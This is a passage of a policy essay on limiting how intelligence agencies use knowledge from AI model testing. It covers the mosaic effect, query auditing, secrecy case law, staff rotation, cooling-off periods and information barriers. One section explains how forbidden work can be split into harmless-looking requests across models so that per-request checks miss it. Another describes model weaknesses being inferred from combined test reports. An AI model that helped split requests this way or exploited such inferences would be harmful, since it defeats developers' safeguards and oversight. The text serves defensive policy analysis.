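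An AI developer would usually be worse off than that. If an agency used a test finding to break into a foreign network, there would be no charge or trial, and the agency would try to keep the operation secret. The developer might never suspect anything. Even if it did, Executive Order 14409 gives it no right to sue, and suspicion is a weak basis for a lawsuit over a secret programme. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that Section 702 surveillance would capture their communications could not sue, because they could not show that it would.

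A contract would give the developer a clearer legal claim, but a court might not be able to rule on it. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), contractors for a stealth aircraft argued that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not resolve that claim without exposing state secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before they sued. A developer that accused an agency of misusing a finding could face the same problem, because the evidence would be in the records of a classified operation.

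The developer's best opportunity to shift the burden of proof to the agency is therefore before it hands over the model. The agreement could require the agency to show where it got the idea whenever it attacks a system through a weakness similar to one in the developer's test results. To avoid depending on a court, the agreement could also require the agency to report these operations to a named reviewer with the necessary clearance, such as the agency's inspector general. The developer would probably never see the evidence, but the agency would have to prove its case to someone who could ask for the operational files and could act without a complaint from the developer, which might not know it had grounds for one.

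## The mosaic effect

An idea's origin is hardest to prove when the idea came from several sources. This should be common if the argument's fifth premise is right that knowledge combines with whatever else its holder knows. The particular danger is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless alone reveal something sensitive when combined.

The mosaic effect differs from accumulation, in which someone gathers many items of the same sort. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a guide to US secrecy rules, discusses a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Each location is a five-hundredth of the secret, and it is unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, should be classified. An agency can limit accumulation by capping how many records one person may retrieve, even if the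 cap is arbitrary. A cap does little against the mosaic effect, because two items may be enough to reveal a secret and neither has to contain any part of it.

### Two bits that reveal nothing alone

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice to choose two bits, A and B, each either 0 or 1. They then set a secret bit, S, to 0 if A and B are the same and to 1 if they differ. Computer scientists call this operation "exclusive or" and write S = A xor B.

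| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who learns that A is 1 knows that S is 1 if B is 0, and 0 if B is 1. Both are equally likely, so she has learned nothing about S. The same is true if she learns only B. Each alone carries 0 bits of information about S, but together they carry 1 bit, which is the whole secret.

A reviewer who checks A and B one at a time will clear both. He judges each item correctly, but he has released S. This is an extreme case, since most real pieces of information reveal at least a little on their own, but it refutes one of the arguments in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which is that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them does no damage in total. When items interact, the total damage is not the sum of the damage each does alone.

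The guide also has a better rule, which is that a classifier must assume the reader is an expert who knows all related unclassified information. A reviewer who follows this rule after releasing A will hold back B, because B gives anyone who has A a full bit of information about S. He could just as well have released B and held back A. But he can apply the rule only if he knows what the reader already has.

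### Why databases leak too

A company might release salary totals from its database but not individual salaries. Someone asks for the total for ten people and gets $640,000, then asks for the total for nine of them and gets $571,000. The tenth person therefore earns $69,000. Refusing questions about small groups doesn't solve the problem, because the same subtraction works with 1,000 people and 999.

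One defence is query auditing. As Shmatikov explains in *Query Auditing*, a program called the auditor checks whether the answer to a new question, combined with all earlier answers, would reveal something forbidden. An offline auditor looks for leaks in answers the database has already given. An online auditor decides whether to answer or refuse.

The online version is harder because refusals can leak information. Suppose someone asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carla, and the answer is $90,000. They then ask for the highest salary among Ann and Ben. If that is also $90,000, the auditor can allow the answer, because Carla might earn any amount up to $90,000. If it is lower, the answer would show that Carla earns exactly $90,000, so the auditor refuses. But anyone who knows how the auditor works can infer Carla's salary from the refusal.

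In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy they called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse a new question using only what the person asking already knows, without looking at the true answer. That person could have predicted the refusal, so he learns nothing from it. However, the auditor has to refuse some harmless questions. In the example, it would refuse the second question even if Ann or Ben also earned $90,000.

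Another defence is to give approximate answers, so that subtracting one total from another gives only a rough figure. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that small errors do not protect people against someone who asks many questions. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an attacker can recover secret information about nearly everyone in a dataset from approximate answers to a fairly large number of simple questions. Each answer rules out datasets that would have given a very different total, and after enough answers, the only ones left closely resemble the real one. For a yes-or-no secret about each of 10,000 people, errors much smaller than 100, the square root of 10,000, do not prevent this.

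The discovery led directly to differential privacy, a method that adds measured noise to a database's answers to limit how much they can together reveal about any one person. The operator can track how much the answers have revealed and stop answering when the total reaches the limit.

### What a person has already read

Databases also leak information when answers are combined, so the first half of the fifth premise applies to data as well as knowledge. The difference is that a database operator can keep a list of every question and answer. The list may be incomplete if users have outside information or pool their answers, but it is a reasonable place to start.

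Nobody has a list of everything an analyst knows. The agency's access logs show which files she opened, but not what she read at university, heard from a colleague at lunch or learned in an earlier job. Suppose two facts are harmless separately but sensitive together. If she learned the first from one of these sources, a reviewer deciding whether to give her the second will see only a harmless item.

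In the 1970s the FBI ran Operation Mosaic, which the Justice Department's summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) describes as a research and public relations effort. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), FBI director William Webster wrote about the project in 1982. He warned that people could expose informants or investigations by combining harmless information released under the Freedom of Information Act with records released at other times, or with their own knowledge. Although the FBI can list the records it has released, it can't list what each requester knows.

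Even with a complete list of what an analyst has read, a reviewer would have many combinations to check. If the analyst has read 100 reports, one more creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. Most of these reveal nothing, and the reviewer has no quick way to find the few that do.

People often fail to combine the information they have. A query auditor has to assume that the person asking will draw every possible conclusion, but an analyst may know both halves of a secret for years and never connect them. The mosaic effect therefore describes what she could work out, which is probably more than she will. But she may make the connection at any time, even after moving to another job, and others may not notice.

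### The mosaic theory in American secrecy law

American courts call this idea the mosaic theory, and the government uses it to justify withholding information that looks harmless. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their international messages. The NSA had put about 1,200 Americans in total on its watchlists over time. The plaintiffs argued that the government could admit or deny intercepting their messages without revealing its methods.

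The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this argument naive. A foreign organisation that had communicated with several of the plaintiffs could work out which circuits the NSA monitored by learning whose messages the agency had acquired and whose it had not. This is similar to the subtraction of salaries, with yes and no in place of totals. The court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" and let the government refuse to answer. The plaintiffs could not continue their case without that answer.

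The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA had paid for research into controlling human behaviour, code-named MKULTRA. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part, and at least two people died as a result. When a lawyer and a doctor asked for the names, the CIA identified the 59 institutions that had agreed to be named, but withheld the other 21 and all the researchers. The Justice Department argued that protecting a source also means withholding apparently harmless facts from which an observer could infer the source's identity. The Court agreed that someone familiar with the project might deduce a researcher's name from the name of the institution.

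The rules for classifying documents apply the same idea to compilations. Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". The relationship must meet the usual standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The previous order contained the same rule, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to give it more attention.

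*Classification of Compilations of Information* objects to classifying a mere collection of unclassified items. It relies on what it calls the keystone principle, which holds that if a whole picture is secret, at least one of its pieces must be secret too. Otherwise an adversary can collect the pieces and assemble the picture without stealing anything. The guide accepts that a compilation may need protection if an expert has added to it, for example by selecting the reliable items or commenting on them.

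The guide describes a dispute that shows how hard it is to protect a whole without protecting its parts. A reporter asked the Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial judge pointed out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early, and in 1982 an appeals court accepted its refusal. The Army was in effect promising to audit queries by hand, which works only if officials link requests from people who may have no apparent connection to each other.

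The compilation rule is even less useful against combinations that someone makes in her head. An official can mark a compiled document as classified and restrict who reads it. But an analyst who has read the unclassified pieces separately may work out the secret relationship without seeing the document, and she and her employer will have no sign that she now knows something classified.

### Claims that are hard to disprove

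Jaffer (2010) notes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a factual claim, but people usually offer it as a legal argument. According to Just Security, since the September 2001 attacks the government has increasingly used it to resist requests for information.

David Pozen, then a law student, criticised this trend in a Yale Law Journal note in December 2005. He accepted that the theory is essentially valid, but objected that agencies apply it in ways nobody can falsify. In a radio interview, *Sum of Its Parts* (WNYC Studios, 2005), he explained that the government claims unknown adversaries could use a piece of information in some unknown way, and a requester can hardly prove that they couldn't. The argument fits almost any document, so it tempts agencies whose other reasons for secrecy are weak.

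In Pozen's most striking example, *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, the government wanted to close a whole category of deportation hearings to the public after the 2001 attacks. The court allowed this without examining the risk in each hearing, and said that it could not see the mosaic itself. Pozen knew of only one Freedom of Information Act case in which the theory had failed. A reporter named Gerstein had asked how often the FBI used warrants that let it search a place without immediately telling the target. The government said these statistics would help criminals avoid such searches, but the court was unconvinced and ordered the statistics released. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national security cases anyway, so this record is weaker evidence of excessive deference than it seems.

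The government replies that its experts can see the other pieces and judges cannot. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 1978, quoting an earlier ruling that a fact may seem trivial to the uninformed but important to someone with a broad view. The government often can't explain the danger in public, because naming the other pieces might complete the picture.

The two coin tosses show that a document can be decisive even though it looks completely harmless, so a judge who sees no danger in it has learned very little. But an agency can also claim this about a document that really is harmless, and the judge has no better way to check. Pozen answered that courts should respect plausible arguments but reject unrealistic ones. Judges can do this more easily if the agency must explain which other pieces would combine with the document and what they would reveal.

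*Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2017) shows how a court can demand this. The law lets the FBI reply that it has no records when a truthful answer might, for example, expose an informant. Ryan Shapiro had filed hundreds of requests about the FBI's investigations of animal rights activists. He and others asked for the internal paperwork from earlier requests, which might show which "no records" replies were untrue. If the FBI withheld the paperwork only in those cases, its refusals would reveal them, just as the auditor's refusal revealed Carla's salary.

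The FBI at first withheld all paperwork of this kind from the previous 25 years. The judge rejected that policy because the FBI was trying "to amass a haystack in which to hide" a few sensitive documents. He wrote that the mosaic theory, taken literally, has little or no limit. The FBI then narrowed its claim to the 42 requests from Shapiro that it had answered with "no records", and explained how they fitted together with his other requests. The judge accepted this version. The FBI would refuse in all 42 cases, whether or not it had hidden anything, so Shapiro could not learn from a refusal which replies were untrue. Simulatable auditing relies on the same principle that a refusal should not depend on what is hidden.

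An accusation of breaking a purpose limit on knowledge could be as hard to disprove as the broadest mosaic claims. If any contribution from a restricted finding to a later idea breaks the rule, an analyst can never show that she obeyed it, and anyone who wants to block her work can accuse her. A usable rule has to specify which findings it covers and what kinds of conclusion people may not draw from them for offensive work. A reviewer could apply such a rule, though it would miss some unforeseen combinations.

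### When a language model puts the pieces together

Both the legal cases and the rules for compilations rest on the assumption that combining information takes effort and skill. Language models weaken that assumption because they can read thousands of documents much faster than a team of analysts and compare reports that no single person would have read. The classification guide's ideal reader is an expert who knows everything already released. That is a useful exaggeration of a human reader, but a capable model with a search tool comes closer to fitting the description.

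This reduces the protection that scattered information used to have. *Classification of Compilations of Information* notes that one reason to classify technical data is to make an adversary spend resources to get them, and it mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that defined substantial effort as 15 person-years. The guide expresses doubt that effort alone justifies classifying a compilation. An official who thinks it does would still have to reconsider if a model could do most of the collecting and sorting in a few days.

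Someone can also divide forbidden work into harmless requests to a model. A developer that checks each request separately has the same problem as the reviewer who cleared A and then B. It can do better by checking the whole conversation, or everything a customer has asked. But if the customer sends half of the requests to another company's model, neither company sees all of them. If an attacker runs a model on his own computers, no company has a record of his requests.

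Models could also help reviewers. Before an agency releases a report or gives it to an analyst, a reviewer could give a model everything the reader is likely to know and ask what it can infer, first without the report and then with it. If the model reaches a sensitive conclusion only with the report, the reviewer has specific evidence of a mosaic effect. A judge with the right clearance could use the same test on a disputed document, which would make some mosaic claims easier to check. The test can't prove that a report is safe, because the model may overlook a connection or lack information that the reader has.

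If an analyst uses a model on the agency's own system to combine her findings, the system can log her questions and the documents the model read. The agency then has a record of part of her reasoning and can see when a restricted finding contributed to a new conclusion. It couldn't see this if she had combined the findings in her head.

### Three permitted reports

In a variation on the invented example, the analyst discovers the class of weakness from three reports she reads over a year, rather than in a single test. She is allowed to use all three for defence.

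- The first report shows that one developer's model fails on tasks with a certain structure. The developer has already repaired the model. The report lists five unusual features of how the company trained it, any of which might have caused the failure.
- The second report shows that another developer's model passes the same tests. That company used four of the same five training features.
- The third report is a survey of which companies use which training features. It contains nothing about safeguards.

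If one of the five features caused the failure, it is probably the one that the second model lacks. The third report shows which other models have that feature. The analyst now has a list of models that are probably weak, although nobody has tested them.

A reviewer could reasonably have cleared each report. The first describes a problem that the developer has fixed, the second is good news, and the third seems unrelated to security. Together they show where a family of models is likely to fail. This conclusion is less certain than the one in the two-bit example. The real cause might be missing from the first report, or the failure might require two features together, in which case some of the models on her list are safe. An attacker could still use the list to decide where to start.

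None of the three reports contains this list, so no purpose tag applies to it. The list also depends on all three reports, which makes it harder for an auditor to work out what she would have done without a restricted one. Both developers could correctly claim that the list derives from their own test results.

A developer should therefore check whether its agreement covers conclusions that rest only partly on its results. A clause limited to findings about its own model would not cover a list of other companies' models. The agreement could also require analysts to record the sources behind any general weakness they infer. The agency could then tag and restrict the written conclusion like any other record, although the rule would depend on analysts noticing and reporting what they had inferred.

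The agency could instead make sure that nobody reads both of the first two reports. That would make the inference much less likely, but it would also stop the defenders from warning the other companies on the list.

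## Staff who move between defence and offence

An agency that stops an analyst from reading two sensitive reports also has to watch where she works next. If she has read the first and transfers to an office where people have read the second, she can tell them what was in the first. The second half of the argument's fifth premise is that knowledge moves when its holder changes jobs. An analyst takes her memories with her, but they help the new office only if her colleagues use her ideas, and groups often ignore newcomers.

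### When groups adopt a newcomer's method

*Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation* (Kane, Argote and Levine, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which small groups made paper sailboats. One member then moved to another group, bringing a production routine that was better or worse than that group's own. The researchers led some groups to feel that they and the newcomer belonged to the same larger group, while other groups saw the newcomer as an outsider.

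Groups that shared an identity with the newcomer were more likely to adopt the newcomer's routine if it was better than their own. Groups that saw the newcomer as an outsider seldom adopted the routine, whether it was better or worse. According to a blog post about the study, *Describe Kane et al (2005) and maybe Levine & Choi (2009)* (2014), every group made more boats as it gained practice. Groups improved more with a newcomer who had a better routine than with one who had a worse routine, but only if they shared an identity with the newcomer.

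In a later experiment, reported in *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, Kane (2010) also varied how easily people could see that a routine was good. A shared identity made the most difference when the routine's advantages were hidden. In *Knowledge transfer*, a summary of this research, Kane explains that people give a fellow group member's idea more thought rather than copying it blindly, and so are more likely to notice that it is good.

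Some of what an analyst knows about AI models has advantages that her new team can't see until they try it. If she suggests starting with tasks of a certain structure, somebody has to spend time testing the idea, and the team is more likely to do that for a colleague than for an outsider. A working attack needs less trust, because she can show them in a minute that it works. A shared identity therefore probably helps most with passing on hunches and methods, which are also the hardest things for a reviewer to trace.

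The experiments involved folding paper boats for an afternoon, which is very different from intelligence work, and nobody had forbidden the newcomers to share what they knew. The results show when a group accepts a method that someone offers, but not whether an analyst under a purpose limit would offer it.

### Why agencies mix attackers and defenders

Defending a network and breaking into one take much the same skills. A red team, for instance, attacks its own side's systems with permission so that someone can repair the weaknesses it finds. Its purpose is defensive, but its members practise attacks daily and could join an offensive unit with little retraining. People who have broken into foreign networks can also tell defenders which defences caused them trouble and are worth copying.

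Rotation also helps an agency keep its staff. Few people have these skills, and private companies pay them more, so an agency that can offer varied work has an advantage. The NSA's development programmes typically move new technical staff through several offices over about three years. By the end, an employee knows people across the agency and thinks of them as colleagues. Kane and her co-authors found that good methods spread under this condition.

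After Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance in 2013, President Obama appointed a panel of five experts. Its report that year, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended turning the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The panel worried about a conflict of interest. Staff who find a way into software may not want anyone to patch it, and senior managers notice a successful break-in more readily than a network that stays secure. The panel also thought that companies and academics would cooperate more willingly with an agency that did not spy.

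The panel accepted that experts learn by both attacking and defending systems, and it did not want to stop knowledge from moving between the two sides. It said they would have to keep working together after a split. A developer that wanted a "defence only" rule would have gained less from the proposal than it might seem. A separate agency would have had its own managers and priorities, but its staff could still have talked to the NSA or applied for jobs there.

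The government did not adopt the recommendation. In 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead merged the defensive directorate with the one that collected foreign communications, because he thought keeping them separate slowed both down. The NSA's current cybersecurity directorate, created in 2019, does both kinds of work.

Britain chose an arrangement between the two when it opened the National Cyber Security Centre in 2016. The centre publishes advice, helps victims of attacks and has its own public identity and chief executive, but it belongs to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so it can use secret intelligence about foreign hackers. Germany had separated defence from offence much earlier. Its Federal Office for Information Security, founded in 1991, grew out of a department of the foreign intelligence service but now answers to the interior ministry.

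For a purpose limit, the main benefit of separate agencies is that staff moves between them are easy to see. Someone who moves has to resign, apply, and go through a hiring process that leaves records. Inside a merged directorate, an analyst may help another team for a week without a formal transfer.

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

People also bring knowledge into an agency from outside. In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use the Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the arrangement. These sources said the engineers were adapting the model to specialised tasks and that it could be useful for getting into networks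 in countries such as China and Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations.

Other outlets that picked up the story disagreed about how the model was being used. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* described the offensive use as already under way. Curry's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) described it as unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation. Part of this disagreement may be about wording, since preparing a model to break into foreign networks is offensive work even if nobody has used it to do so yet. As of 6 June, neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos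 AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

The fullest later account is a New York Times article from August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, including Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Current and former officials described tests of how well the model could hack into highly protected foreign systems. This is good evidence that the NSA was exploring offensive uses, but it does not establish that the model or the engineers took part in an actual attack.

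It also does not show that anyone broke a purpose limit. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Pentagon officials said Anthropic first gave them 25 pages of restrictions, which later shrank to two conditions. The company did not want the military to use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Neither condition would prevent the NSA from hacking a foreign government. The public does not know what terms cover the engineers' work.

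An agency can learn a lot about a model from its developer's engineers without seeing a test report. An engineer who has worked on a model knows where it tends to fail, which safeguards its developer added in a hurry, and which prompts get the best results from it. She can explain this in a conversation, which rules about transcripts or test results would not cover. If a developer allows its test results to be used only for defence but sends engineers to work beside an offensive team, the engineers may make that restriction pointless.

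Engineers can also bring knowledge back to their company. An engineer who helps the NSA adapt a model may learn which kinds of weakness the agency looks for and how well competitors' models perform. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* points out that, under Executive Order 14409, the agency tells developers about its classified assessments only "as appropriate". An embedded engineer with a security clearance could therefore know something about her company's model that she is not allowed to tell her manager. She would then be under a purpose limit herself, and would have to plan her next project as though she had never worked at the agency.

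After the export controls of June 2026, the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos, according to a US official cited by The Economist's defence editor and reported in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). They had been authorised to use it through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model. Anthropic could withdraw the model overnight, but the red teams kept whatever they had learned from using it.

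### How quickly a unit fills with former testers

A little arithmetic shows how far knowledge can spread through ordinary transfers. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real unit. Suppose that each year an offensive unit replaces a random 10% of its people with analysts who used to test AI models. After one year, 90% of the unit has never tested a model. The next year's replacements leave 90% of that 90%, and so on, so the share of former testers after *n* years is

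1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The share reaches 27% after three years and 41% after five. It rises more slowly than 10 percentage points a year because some of the people who leave are former testers. If the unit always replaced its longest-serving staff first, the share would reach 30% after three years and 50% after five.

A team can use a finding if just one member knows it. The third column gives the chance that a team of five, picked at random from a large unit, includes at least one former tester. The last column gives the chance that the team includes at least one former tester who learned a particular finding, assuming only a fifth of the testers did.

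| Years of rotation | Former testers in the unit | Team of five includes a former tester | Team of five includes someone who knows the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% | 24% |
| 5 | 41% | 93% | 35% |

After five years, almost every team has a former tester on it, though 59% of the unit has never tested a model. The agency can lower the risk considerably by telling fewer testers about each finding. A manager with a list of former testers could also staff a sensitive operation entirely from that 59%, but without the list she would probably include a former tester by accident.

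The table counts people who know a finding, but not all of them will use it. Some will have forgotten it, some will obey the rule, and some will make a suggestion that nobody adopts. The table also leaves out anyone who heard about a finding in casual conversation.

### Cooling-off periods

One way to slow this spread is a cooling-off period, during which an exposed person may not take up certain work. How much it helps depends on how long her knowledge stays useful. If that knowledge loses half its value every *h* years, the share left after *t* years is 2^(−t/h).

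Suppose a finding about a particular model loses half its value every year. A one-year cooling-off period then halves the value of what the analyst brings to her new unit, and a two-year period cuts it to a quarter. A single working attack that loses half its value every three months would retain about 6% after one year. But if a general method of searching for weaknesses takes ten years to lose half its value, it would retain 93% after one year. The agency would have to keep her out of offensive work for ten years to halve the method's value.

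These rates are assumptions, but their order is probably right, because working attacks tend to become obsolete sooner than classes of weakness or search methods. A single cooling-off period for everyone is therefore likely to be too long for some knowledge and too short for the rest. It would make more sense to base the period on what each analyst has seen, and to end it early if the finding becomes public.

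A cooling-off period does less to reduce the number of exposed people. If every former tester waits a year before joining the offensive unit, former testers make up 34% of the unit after five years instead of 41%, though their knowledge is older when they join.

The waiting period also has to start from the analyst's last exposure, because if she goes on testing unreleased models during that year, she will finish it with new findings. She has to spend the time on other work, such as training new staff or studying weaknesses that are already public, so the agency loses a tester a year before the offensive unit gains her. That is a large loss if a normal posting lasts three years.

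### Barring someone from a job because of what he knows

Companies have asked courts to impose cooling-off periods. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California until November 1994, when he accepted a job at Quaker, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had promised to keep PepsiCo's secrets, and he knew its plans for 1995, including prices and the markets where it meant to attack competitors.

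PepsiCo sued before Redmond could start his new job at Quaker. It had no evidence that he had taken documents, but argued that he could not do the job without using what he knew. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that unless Redmond had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on PepsiCo's secrets whenever he made decisions about Quaker's drinks. The court upheld an order that kept him out of the job until May 1995 and permanently forbade him to disclose the secrets.

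Lawyers call this reasoning the inevitable disclosure doctrine. It fits the third premise well, because it restricts the job on the assumption that a court can't monitor how someone uses what they know. The court also considered how quickly the knowledge would age. By May much of PepsiCo's plan for the year would have been visible in the shops, so a delay of about six months removed a good part of the danger without ending Redmond's career.

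Courts have been wary of the doctrine since then. Even in Redmond's case, the judges gave weight to signs that he and Quaker had not been candid with PepsiCo. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, because it effectively imposes a ban on working for competitors that the employee never agreed to. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets judges put conditions on a new job based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, but "not merely on the information the person knows".

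Barring people from jobs to protect trade secrets also seems to reduce innovation. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can stop someone from taking a job in which they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) compared inventors in US states whose courts adopted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, and found that adopting it harmed innovation. Its patent-based measure is imperfect because a company that can protect its secrets more easily has less reason to patent its inventions.

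An agency is in a simpler position than PepsiCo was, because it decides where its staff work. Until an analyst resigns, it can move her to another desk without going to court or proving that she would misuse what she knows.

### Former intelligence staff in the United Arab Emirates

In September 2021 the US Justice Department announced an agreement with three men who had worked for American intelligence agencies or the military. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had gone to the United Arab Emirates to work for an American contractor that the US government had licensed to provide services there. In 2016 they moved to a local company, which news reports identified as DarkMatter. They became senior managers in a team that broke into phones and computers for the Emirati government. The team's tools included attacks that took over a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

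The men's former employer had told its staff that they would need a new licence to do such work for the local company, but the men did not get one. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to break export rules and hacking laws. Under the agreement, the government would drop the charges after three years if they kept to its terms. The men agreed to pay about $1.69 million between them, gave up any chance of another US security clearance, and accepted limits on their future jobs.

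The export rules cover "defense services", which include helping a foreign government to use certain military or intelligence technology. Prosecutors therefore had to show only that the men had provided such help without a licence, not which of their ideas came from their time in American intelligence. A rule against using what one learned at the NSA would have raised the problem of derivative use, because the government would have had to trace each technique back to its source. That is harder than establishing where a person works or whether he has a licence.

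However, the government acted slowly, reaching the agreement more than two and a half years after Reuters described the operation in detail in early 2019. By then the team had broken into the phones, and no penalty could take back what the men had taught their Emirati colleagues.

Congress responded in March 2022 with a law that bars people who leave certain US intelligence jobs from working for a foreign government for 30 months. It later made the bar permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia. If, as assumed earlier, a finding loses half its value each year and a method takes ten years to do so, the 30-month cooling-off period would leave 18% of the finding's value and 84% of the method's. The law probably does more by discouraging people from taking such jobs, and by letting prosecutors act on the employment itself, than by giving the knowledge time to lose value.

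None of these rules affects the analyst in the invented example, who moved from one part of her own government to another. A developer that wants to limit such moves needs to ask for a restriction in its agreement.

### What a ban on rotation would cost

The strictest rule would bar anyone who has worked in defence from ever working in offence. The agency could easily check compliance, since its personnel files show who has worked where, and the rule would have stopped the analyst from joining the offensive unit.

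But barring staff from moving to offensive work would also weaken the defence that the testing is meant to support. Many of the best testers like breaking into things, and some of them would refuse a defensive job if it closed off the other half of the agency. Others would leave for private companies, where the agency can't control what they do with their knowledge. Less skilled people might then test a developer's model and miss weaknesses that an attacker would later find.

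A narrower ban would disrupt staffing less. Suppose an agency has 1,000 defenders, 50 of whom test unreleased models. A ban covering only those 50 leaves the other 950 free to move to offence. It works only if the 50 don't discuss their findings widely, so the agency also needs a list of everyone they have told.

The ban also need not apply in both directions. A "defence only" rule lets people use what they learned in offence to improve defences, so experienced attackers could still become testers, the move from which developers have the most to gain. However, an attacker who spends two years testing models could not return to her old unit, and if she knows this beforehand she may never leave it. A cooling-off period would let her return eventually, but she would bring back whatever she learned in testing that was not yet out of date.

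## Information barriers between people

Cooling-off periods and rotation bans apply to people who already know a restricted finding. An agency can't make people forget the finding, so it uses an information barrier, also called an ethical screen or a Chinese wall, to keep most people from learning it and to separate the few who must know it from anyone who must not act on it.

An information barrier between people does not have to be perfect to work. It is enough if breaches are rare and somebody outside has a fair chance of catching them, which is about as much as people expect of laws against theft. A sceptic can object that nobody could ever enforce such a barrier, because one remark over lunch is enough to breach it, neither person has a reason to report the conversation, and no system logs it. If that is right, limits on knowledge are worthless as well as weaker than limits on data.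 But a single working barrier would disprove the claim that none ever works.

### A rule based on what people have already read

Financial firms enforced information barriers by hand before computers could help. For example, an analyst who knows one oil company's confidential plans may not advise its rival. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), turned this practice into an exact rule for a computer system. They sort files by company and group competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". A person may read files about only one company in each class, but may choose which.

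Military systems of the time decided who could read a document by comparing its classification with the reader's clearance. Under the Brewer-Nash rule, whether a person may open a file depends on what they have opened before, so the computer keeps a table of who has read what. Suppose the computer holds files on one bank and two oil companies, and two analysts, Dora and Felix, start work.

| Step | Request | Already read | Decision |
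|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dora asks to read about Oil Company A | Nothing | Allowed |
| 2 | Dora asks to read about the bank | Oil Company A | Allowed, because the bank does not compete with the oil company |
| 3 | Dora asks to read about Oil Company B | Oil Company A, the bank | Refused |
| 4 | Felix asks to read about Oil Company B, then the bank | Nothing | Allowed |
| 5 | Dora asks to write in the bank's files | Oil Company A, the bank | Refused |

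The last refusal stops Dora from passing Oil Company A's secrets to Felix through the bank's files, which they are both allowed to read.

A dual-mission agency could put its AI test results and its files on offensive operations in one conflict class. The analyst in the invented example would then have lost access to the offensive files when she first opened a test result, without anyone needing to judge her intentions. The agency could also treat competing developers as another conflict class, which would have kept her from combining two developers' reports.

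The rule requires a lot of staff. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and it may need more. If five analysts cover five different car makers but all of them have opened Oil Company A's files, none of them may open Oil Company B's. An agency that tested six developers' models under this rule would need at least six testers, and none of them could compare two models, although comparison is a good way to recognise a general weakness. The rule on writing is stricter still. Kessler (1992) pointed out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that it lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life.

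Brewer and Nash let everyone read sanitised information, which no longer reveals the company it came from. That works for sales figures, but it would not help with a class of weakness in AI models, because an attacker can use the weakness just as well without knowing which developer's model revealed it.

The computer also records only what people read on it. If Dora tells Felix about Oil Company A in the lift, the table doesn't change, and he can still read about Oil Company B. An agency that adopted the rule would still have to stop people from telling each other what they had read.

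### Banks that trade their borrowers' shares

Banks provide the best evidence on whether people pass on secrets they are supposed to keep, because someone who learns a secret about a company can profit by trading its shares, and trades leave records. A company that borrows from a bank may tell it about a planned takeover or a coming loss before the public knows. The bank may also trade shares or own funds that do. Insider trading laws forbid the bank's traders from using what its lenders know, and banks put barriers between the two groups.

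Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, studied mutual funds that belonged to the same group as a bank. After the bank made a loan, these funds bought far more of the borrower's shares than other funds did. These holdings returned up to 1.6% a month more than the funds' shares in similar companies that had not borrowed from the bank. The pattern appeared largely in funds near the bank, which suggests that the information passed between people who knew each other.

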